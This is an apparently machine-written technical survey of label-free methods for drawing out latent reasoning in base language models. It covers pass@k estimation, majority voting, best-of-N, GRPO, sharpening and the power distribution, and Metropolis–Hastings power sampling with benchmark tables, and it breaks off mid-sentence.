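# Eliciting hidden abilities from base language models without labels

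## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A base language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, with no further training to follow instructions or earn rewards. When given the same mathematics problem ten times, such a model will often produce several different answers, and sometimes one of them is right even though the first was wrong. Over the past few years, researchers have found several ways to raise the accuracy of base models without supplying correct answers. Some methods draw many outputs and choose among them, while others train the model further on its own outputs. All of them favour outputs that the model already makes probable or that agree with one another. Karan and Du (2025) reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a sampling procedure using only a base model's own probabilities came close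 to the accuracy of reinforcement learning with correct answers, and exceeded it on some tasks.

An ability that appears only after elicitation may not have been there all along. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, traces the term "evals gap" to the evaluation group Apollo Research, which used it for models that fail a bare test but succeed once testers add tools or a better set-up. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) is enough to bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. The paper counts a model as having a capability only if its average performance across many questions and phrasings stays clearly above a baseline, so one right answer in a thousand is not enough.

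Work on sampling needs a looser definition, in which a latent capability is correct reasoning that a model can produce under some sampling or prompting but rarely produces by default. Most of this section is about how to count how often that reasoning appears. Most of the evidence on label-free methods comes from mathematics problems and from open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The results may not hold for larger models or for tasks without a single right answer.

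### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

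A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A worked solution can be hundreds of tokens long, so any particular solution, right or wrong, is usually very improbable, and only comparisons between solutions are informative.

Sampling from the model means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the text ends. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The sampler divides every score by the temperature t before converting scores to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at t = 1, then lowering t to 0.5 squares and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As t approaches zero, all the probability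 moves to the top token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same text every time. Temperature acts on one token at a time, unlike the power distribution, which reweights whole outputs.

Neither extreme works well for open-ended prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web. Searching for the most probable continuation produced bland text that fell into loops. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced text that became incoherent. They attributed the incoherence to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together hold a fair share of the probability. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. Many of the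 experiments on reasoning use this method. The finding about loops also suggests that highly probable text can be poor, at least for stories and news.

### One try and many tries

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. For one problem, this is the model's success rate p, and for a benchmark, it is the mean of p over all the problems.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has an expected pass@1 of 5% on that problem, but an expected pass@8 of about 34% and an expected pass@64 of about 96%.

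In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed. They proposed drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

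pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only failures. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three contain no success, so the estimate is 50%. The naive formula would give 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. Averaged over repeated experiments, the estimator returns exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate values up to pass@100. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one model of 679 million parameters it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety among the samples costs accuracy on a single try and pays off over a hundred.

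Two models with the same average benchmark score can differ greatly in how many problems they can solve at all. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@64 of 50%. A model that solves each problem on half of its tries has the same pass@1 but a pass@64 of almost 100%.

Pass@k also requires somebody who can recognise the right answer. In the 5% example, 64 tries yield on average about three correct answers and sixty wrong ones. A user without an answer key has to choose among them, and there are two common ways to do this.

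Majority vote, or maj@k, takes the most frequent final answer among k samples and ignores the reasoning that led to it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for step-by-step reasoning under the name "self-consistency". With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5%, under greedy decoding, to 74.4%. The right answer only needs more votes than any other answer. If it comes up 20% of the time and every wrong answer comes up less than 5% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. But taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong when one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, for example 45% to 40%.

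Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from a separate model, but in label-free work it is the model's own log-probability, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the output. Chen and colleagues tried this on Codex-S, a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code. A single sample solved 37.7% of their problems. Choosing among 100 samples by mean log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and using the tests to choose solved 77.5%. Ranking by total log-probability instead of the mean could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, which penalizes longer programs.

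The gap between 44.5% and 77.5% comes from having no checker, and drawing more samples does not necessarily close it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already tuned to follow instructions, on 128 competition mathematics problems. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best of their methods for selecting an answer, which included majority vote and learned scoring models, improved from 40.50% to 41.41%. Pass@k is therefore a poor guide to how many problems a label-free method can get a model to answer correctly.

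### Training with a checker

Researchers usually compare label-free methods to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a kind of training that uses correct answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result against a known answer or runs tests on it. The model earns a fixed reward if the result passes and nothing otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

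The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model generates a group of answers to each question, 64 in the original work. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a group of eight with two correct answers has an average reward of 0.25, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in positively scored answers and lowers it for the others. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves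 computation.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which the model would most need new ways of reasoning.

"Without labels" means that the method cannot use correct answers, human ratings of outputs, or outside checkers such as unit tests or proof-checking software. It may use the questions, the model's own outputs and the probabilities the model assigns to them. Researchers often use the term more broadly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) counts any reward that needs no human effort as unsupervised. It divides these rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the model alone, and external ones, which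 draw on something else, such as a large collection of existing text. Only the intrinsic rewards are label-free in the strict sense.

A method described as unsupervised can still depend on labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe majority voting as entirely unsupervised, and the vote itself uses no labels, but their arithmetic prompts contained eight worked examples written by people. A researcher who picks the temperature that scores best on a benchmark has also used that benchmark's answers. Scoring a finished method against an answer key doesn't make the method supervised, because the method doesn't use the key.

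Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) picked at random from the test questions of a larger collection called MATH.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest with 30 problems a year across its two papers, so that a single problem moves a one-year score by more than three points.
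- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each.
- HumanEval is the set of 164 hand-written Python tasks that Chen and colleagues built for their study, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per task.

### Three ways for a score to rise

Suppose a method raises a base model's pass@1 on a benchmark by twenty points. The model may have become more reliable on problems it already solved in many of its attempts, which is a reduction in variance. It may now solve problems it used to solve only rarely, which means the method brought out a latent capability. Or it may solve problems the base model never solved at any sampling budget tried, which would be a new capability. The table shows one hypothetical problem of each kind.

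| Kind of gain | Success rate before and after | pass@64 before and after | pass@1,024 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced variance | 60% → 95% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Latent capability | 1% → 40% | 47% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| New capability | 0 successes in 1,024 tries → 40% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

(Percentages rounded to the nearest whole number.)

Pass@1 rises by 35 to 40 points in every row, so it can't distinguish the cases. Reduced variance leaves pass@k flat once k exceeds a handful. Accuracy under a large majority vote also stays flat, because an answer that comes up 60% of the time was already winning. With a latent capability, pass@k rises at small and middling k, but the base model catches up once k is large enough for it to find the answer unaided. Only a new capability raises pass@k at the largest k anyone tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize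 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* interprets results similarly. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays level or falls, the paper takes this to mean that training redistributed probability within what the base model could already do.

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early case of the pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its model's majority-vote accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks but did not change pass@K, and the developers concluded that training had promoted correct answers already among the model's top K. The rise in majority-vote accuracy suggests that training did more than reduce variance, since on some problems the right answer must have overtaken a more common wrong one. However, training started from an instruction-tuned model, and a benchmark average mixes problems of all three kinds with problems on which the model got worse. Success rates for individual problems are much better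 evidence, but papers report them less often.

Whether an ability counts as latent or new depends on how many samples we draw. A language model gives every token some probability, so every finite text has some chance of appearing. Brown and colleagues note that with unlimited samples such a model would solve everything. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would do so, given an astronomical number of tries. "Never solved" therefore means only "not solved in the k tries we made", which for moderate k is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the statisticians' rule of three to show that zero successes in 128 tries is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of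 about 2.3%. They treat problems below that rate as beyond the model, problems above 12.5% (one success in eight) as reliably within it, and those in between as transitional.

Whether an ability counts as latent or new can depend on how many times the base model is sampled. Suppose its true success rate on a problem is 0.2%. In 128 tries, it has a 77% chance of failing every time, which would make a later success look like a new capability. It has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,048 tries, and the capability would then count as latent. Sampler settings also matter, because nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens and can reduce a rare solution's probability to exactly zero.

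Allowing a very large number of attempts has the opposite problem, because it makes almost any model look capable. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters that gets 0.27% of their competition mathematics problems right on a single attempt. It produced a correct final answer at least once for 57% of the problems, but few people would take this as evidence of a hidden mathematical ability.

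## What is sharpening, and why should a probable answer be a correct one?

Sampling thousands of answers turns up correct ones but doesn't show which ones they are. Sharpening needs no answer key because it moves probability towards the outputs that the model already produces most often. According to *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), this should help when the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than the wrong answers combined. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong ones have 0.35 and 0.25, a single sample is wrong 60% of the time. Any procedure that shifts probability to the most probable answer will make the model right more often on this problem.

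*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score that comes from the model alone. The score can be the log-probability of the response, the share of other samples that reach the same answer, or a grade that the model produces when prompted to mark the response. A procedure that uses only a model's own outputs can't add information that the model lacks, so the paper offers a computational explanation for why sharpening could work. Computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the text with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient method works for every model. A model can therefore give a response a high score but rarely produce it in ordinary sampling.

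### The power distribution

The simplest precise version of sharpening raises the probability of every whole text to a power α and rescales so that the results add up to one:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all possible texts y

This is the power distribution, which Karan and Du proposed as a target for reasoning tasks. At α = 1 it equals the base model's distribution. For α above 1, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 2^α times as probable. As α goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the most probable text, or splits equally if several texts tie. Z is a sum over more texts than any computer could list, so drawing from p_α takes special algorithms, which the next section covers.

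The same α can be mild on one problem and drastic on another, as Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) point out in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. If one solution is three times as probable as another, α = 4 stretches the ratio to 81. If it is a thousand times as probable, which easily happens between texts of several hundred tokens, the ratio becomes a trillion. For α close to 1, Yang and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

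KL(p_α ‖ p) ≈ ½ × (α − 1)² × variance of log p(x)

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from q, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. So the same exponent changes the distribution much more on a problem where the model's solutions vary widely in log-probability.

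On MATH-500, Karan and Du got their best results at α = 4, but accuracy changed little above α = 2. Part of the reason may be that, when texts are long, a handful of solutions could already hold nearly all the probability at α = 2. They also warn that maximising probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

### Why low temperature is something else

Low-temperature sampling at t = 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, and people often assume that it draws from the power distribution. It does not. The difference lies in how each method weighs a candidate for the next token. Many complete texts begin with the tokens so far plus that candidate, and each has its own probability. The two weights, before rescaling, are:

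- power distribution: the sum, over all those texts, of p(text)^α
- low temperature: (the sum, over all those texts, of p(text))^α

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow a token and then raises the sum to a power, so a token scores well if it leads to many individually improbable continuations. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power before adding them up, so a token scores well only if it leads to at least one text that is probable as a whole.

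A language with two letters and two-letter texts shows the effect. (Karan and Du give a similar example, but its probabilities add up to 0.90.) Let p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = 0.28, p(bb) = 0.28 and p(aa) = 0, and take α = 2. The power distribution favors a as the first letter, with a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 against 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 for b. Low temperature favors b, because it adds the probabilities of the two texts starting with b before squaring, which gives b a weight of (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 and leaves a at 0.194.

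| Text | Base model | Low temperature (t = 0.5) | Power distribution (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

(Percentages rounded.)

Lowering the temperature has made the most probable text less likely than it was under the base model. Greedy decoding starts with b, so it never produces ab. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable text if that text has more than half of the total probability. Below one half it can fail, as it does here. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

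This matters for reasoning because an early choice can determine whether a solution succeeds. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a toy model that answers "what is 2+2" either by guessing or by planning and then calculating. Guessing is the more probable first step, but planning and then calculating gives the right answer 95% of the time. Low temperature makes the guess even more likely, while the power distribution with α = 4 favours the plan because it leads to a more probable complete text. The toy model's numbers were chosen so that the most probable complete text is also correct, which isn't guaranteed for real problems.

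### The link to reinforcement learning

The power distribution is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose we train a model q to earn a high reward r(x), starting from a base model p, and we charge it for drifting away from p. The quantity to maximise is

(average of r(x) over texts drawn from q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible q is

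q*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z again a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, is short. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into −β times the average, over texts drawn from q, of

log [ q(x) / (p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The denominator equals Z × q*(x) by the definition of q*, so the objective is β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q. The second term is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum.

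If the reward is the base model's log-probability, scaled so that r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x), then exp(r(x)/β) is p(x)^(α−1), and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x)^α. Huang and colleagues write the same result with an unscaled reward of log p(x), which gives an exponent of 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. Removing the penalty corresponds to α going to infinity, and Korbak and colleagues describe how the model then collapses onto the highest-scoring output and loses its variety.

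Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This makes sharpening odd, because the evidence comes from the prior itself. At α = 2, the base model's probabilities are used twice, once as the prior and once as the evidence. A checker supplies evidence from outside the model. If correct texts earn 1 and others earn 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct text by e^(1/β) before rescaling, including correct texts that the base model considered unlikely. But neither reward can raise the probability of a text if it is exactly zero under the base model. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, which actual training runs don't reach.

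### What it takes to sharpen a model

Huang and colleagues ask how many responses a learning algorithm must sample from a model to sharpen it. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the original model's most probable response. The algorithm can also look up the probability the original model gives each sampled response, and m is the total number of responses it samples.

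The number of draws the learner needs depends on a quantity called the coverage coefficient, C. It is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives to its most probable response. If p is 1% on every prompt, C is 100, and the learner needs about 100 draws to see that response once. Because C averages reciprocals, a few prompts with very small p can dominate it. If p is one in a million on just 1% of prompts, C is at least 10,000.

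Their first theorem is a lower bound. In the worst case, any method that works by drawing and scoring responses needs at least about

m ≈ C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

draws, where |Π| is the number of different models that the learner has to choose between. The next theorem shows that a simple method nearly achieves this. The method runs best-of-N by log-probability on each prompt and fine-tunes the model to imitate the winners. Its cost grows as C × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δε²), so it matches the lower bound apart from logarithms and the dependence on δ. The theorem assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the distribution of those best-of-N winners in a single draw, which is not obvious for a network of fixed size.

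Reinforcement learning with the log-probability as its reward has a similar guarantee under more assumptions. The class must contain the optimum q* from the previous section, and no model in it can be too far from the base model. The most probable response must also be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ². Without this margin, two responses could have nearly equal rewards, and training would need extreme precision to separate them. But a version that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage. For one simple family of models, which Huang and colleagues call stylised, this exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

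Taken literally, the coverage condition is very demanding for written-out reasoning. If a solution has 300 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove versions of their results for responses close to the most probable one, which need much less coverage. They also find it encouraging that models in repeated-sampling studies produce a correct answer within a modest number of tries. However, those studies count every text that reaches the right answer, while the theorems concern particular texts.

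The theorems describe only how much work it takes to reach a model's most probable response, not whether that response is correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the response is useful.

### Sharpening texts or sharpening answers

A worked solution consists of some reasoning followed by a final answer, and many lines of reasoning can reach the same answer. The power distribution treats each of them as a rival to the others. The alternative is to add up the probability of all the texts that end in a given answer and sharpen the totals. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write this as

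m(a) = sum of p(z, a) over all lines of reasoning z, and then p_α(a) = m(a)^α / (sum of m(b)^α over all answers b)

When α is a whole number, this is the distribution of answers you would get by drawing α solutions independently and keeping the answer only when they all agree. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the answer with the highest total probability, which is also the answer that a majority vote over very many samples would pick.

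The two kinds of sharpening can favor different answers. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer by two solutions, each with a probability of 0.20, and one wrong answer by a single solution with a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.35 is spread over 35 solutions, each giving a different wrong answer. With α = 4, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Base model | Texts sharpened | Answers sharpened |
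|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40% | 45% | 87% |
| Leading wrong answer | 25% | 55% | 13% |
| All other answers | 35% | under 1% | under 1% |

Sharpening the texts raises the accuracy of a single sample from 40% to 45%, mostly by making the scattered errors less likely. But it also makes a wrong answer the most probable one, so a majority vote that was correct before sharpening is now wrong. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They compared majority votes over eight ordinary samples with votes over samples sharpened at α = 4, using three models and three benchmarks. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by as much as 18.5 points. In the setting they examined most closely, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions but reduced the correct answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer.

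Arzhantsev and colleagues compared the two targets on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, ordinary sampling scored 80.6%, power sampling 76.2%, their answer-level method just over 90%, and a majority vote among 32 samples 92.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the vote scored 22.9% and their method up to 28.0%. Correct programs rarely match word for word, so a vote that counts identical strings finds few matches. However, Qwen3-1.7B has had training beyond pretraining, so it is not a base model. Power sampling also only approximates its target, so its low score may be due to the sampler as much as the target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution is worth aiming at. Huang and colleagues also found that scoring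 responses by agreement on the answer generally gave larger gains than scoring them by log-probability.

Sharpening answers can still lower accuracy. The three answers from the start of this section have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Sharpening with α = 4 changes these to about 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09. Accuracy on the problem rises from 40% to 58% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 25% to 9% if the last one is. Whether sharpening helps depends on confidence-correctness alignment, the degree to which a model's most probable outputs are also the correct ones.

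### When does confidence go with correctness?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it can assign high probability to a common mistake. There are still reasons to expect some alignment between probability and correctness. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the pretrained model already contains the missing supervision. They study methods that search for a jointly probable set of answers to many questions, where each answer is predictable from the others. They prove that preferring such sets gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy when the model's probabilities approximate the process that generates the true answers as closely as possible. In practice, a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. The theorem assumes that the learner also has some labelled examples, and extending it to no labels rests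 on a conjecture.

A more direct argument concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining might produce this. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence a little, and training should find such an easy improvement. But to make this adjustment, the model must in effect be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

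They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. For each question they sampled many answers, used another language model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the explanation, since a model can't easily predict its answer before working through the problem. Instruction tuning also disrupted calibration.

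Calibration would guarantee that answer-level sharpening helps on average, though perhaps not by much. Suppose many questions each have three possible answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each answer is right exactly as often as its probability indicates. A single sample is then right 34.5% of the time, sharpening with α = 4 raises this to about 37%, and always taking the most probable answer raises it to 40%. Much larger gains require a model whose most probable answer is right more often than its probability suggests. Most experiments in this field use step-by-step reasoning, where Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration unreliable, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Sharpening can still work there because it needs only the right ranking of outputs, not accurate probabilities.

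Huang and colleagues tested the ranking on mathematics, logic and science questions. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, and picking the most probable of 50 responses beat taking a single ordinary sample. Compared with greedy decoding, this method improved results for at least one model on every task and on at least one task for every model, but it did worse in some combinations. Drawing more samples also sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be informative or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Nearly all of the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

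He et al. picked 25 problems from MATH-500 at random and trained a separate copy of a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on each one, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, the answer under greedy decoding stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two of the other three answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The direction of the change seemed to depend on whether the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

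## How can a model be sharpened at sampling time, and what does it gain?

Researchers used best-of-N and majority voting to get better answers from unchanged models years before anyone proposed the power distribution. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou had models begin their answers with each of several likely first tokens and then continue greedily. Some of the resulting texts worked through the problem step by step, which the ordinary greedy answer often did not. The models' confidence in the final answer also tended to be higher in those texts, so it could be used to pick them out without labels. These methods all choose among finished outputs, whereas power sampling intervenes while the model is still writing.

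### Propose, compare, keep or discard

Drawing directly from the power distribution would require computing Z, the sum over all possible texts. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this. At each step, it proposes a changed version of the current text and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, in which Z cancels. After enough steps, the texts it passes through follow the power distribution.

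Karan and Du adapt the algorithm to language models in five steps:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a cut at random, with every position in the text so far equally likely.
3. Delete everything from the cut onwards and regenerate it up to the end of the current block, again at temperature 0.25.
4. Switch to the new version with probability A, given below, and otherwise keep the old one.
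5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, fix the result, and return to step 1.

The process ends when the model produces its end marker, or after 16 blocks (3,072 tokens). Fixing a block only means that the next round starts from it. Later cuts can fall anywhere, so the sampler can still rewrite the opening. The probability of switching from the current text x to the proposed text x′ is

A = min{1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]}

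with α = 4. Here q(x′ | x) is the probability that steps 2 and 3 turn x into x′. The first fraction favors the text that is more probable under the base model. The second compensates for the way the sampler makes its proposals, since texts that low-temperature sampling produces often would otherwise come up too often.

For example, in the two-letter language from the previous section, p(ab) = 0.44 and p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.28. Suppose α = 2, the current text is ba, and the cut falls at the first letter. Low-temperature sampling proposes ab 38% of the time and ba 31% of the time. The ratio for a move from ba to ab is therefore (0.44² / 0.28²) × (0.31 / 0.38), or about 2, so the sampler always accepts it. The ratio for the opposite move is one half, so the sampler accepts that move half of the time. Repeating these moves raises the share of ab from 38% to 55%, its share under the power distribution.

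The formula simplifies when the proposal temperature is 1/α, as it is here. Low-temperature sampling gives each token the probability p^α / s, where s is the sum of p^α over the whole vocabulary at that point in the text. The p^α terms cancel, leaving the product of s over the regenerated part of the new text, divided by the same product for the old text. With α = 4, s is about 0.96 where one token has 99% of the probability and 0.125 where two tokens have 50% each. So the sampler tends to keep the version with more certain next-token predictions.

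The guarantee holds only in the limit of many steps, and ten is a small number. Talwar and colleagues argue that with practical amounts of compute, the samplers do not really draw from the power distribution. Karan and Du found that two steps per block raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 3 to 4 points over no steps. Going from two steps to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points, and accuracy then levelled off.

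Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates N × T² / (4B) tokens, where N is the number of steps per block, T the length of the text and B the block size. For their average MATH-500 solution of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, include some smaller terms that this estimate leaves out. Their formula for the multiple, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, gives about 12 for the same settings. The running times they measured were worse still, at 10 to 43 times those of ordinary sampling, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Karan and Du compare the compute needed to run their sampler on a benchmark with that of one pass of GRPO training over an equally large set of questions, with eight attempts at each. But unlike training, which is done once, the sampler needs this extra compute for every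 question.

### What the sampler scored

Karan and Du tested three models. Qwen2.5-7B is a general base model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version specialised in mathematics. The third, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, has had instruction tuning, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here. For comparison, they used versions of each model trained with GRPO on the MATH training questions. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests with no answer key, on which GPT-4-turbo judges whether a model's response is better than its own. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for length, and the other scores are the percentage correct on a single try.

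| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
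| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500, where GRPO had the advantage of training on similar questions. It beat GRPO on HumanEval by 3.6 and 6.1 points. Its largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor measure of power sampling because the GRPO training run failed. Training lowered that model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4% and barely changed its MATH-500 score.

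Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, achieves 60% to 80% of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Power sampling adds the remaining 3 to 8 points. On AlpacaEval with Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling.

Karan and Du give examples of solutions where power sampling and GRPO differ. One problem asks for the remainder when −11,213,141 is divided by 18. The GRPO model added up the digits, a shortcut that works for 9 but not for 18, and answered 4. The power sampler did the long division and got the correct answer, 13. Its MATH-500 solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 671 for GRPO, although nothing in power sampling rewards length.

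### Looking ahead one token at a time

*Scalable Power Sampling* does away with the accept-or-reject loop. It starts from an exact identity. Given the text so far, the power distribution chooses the next token v with a probability proportional to

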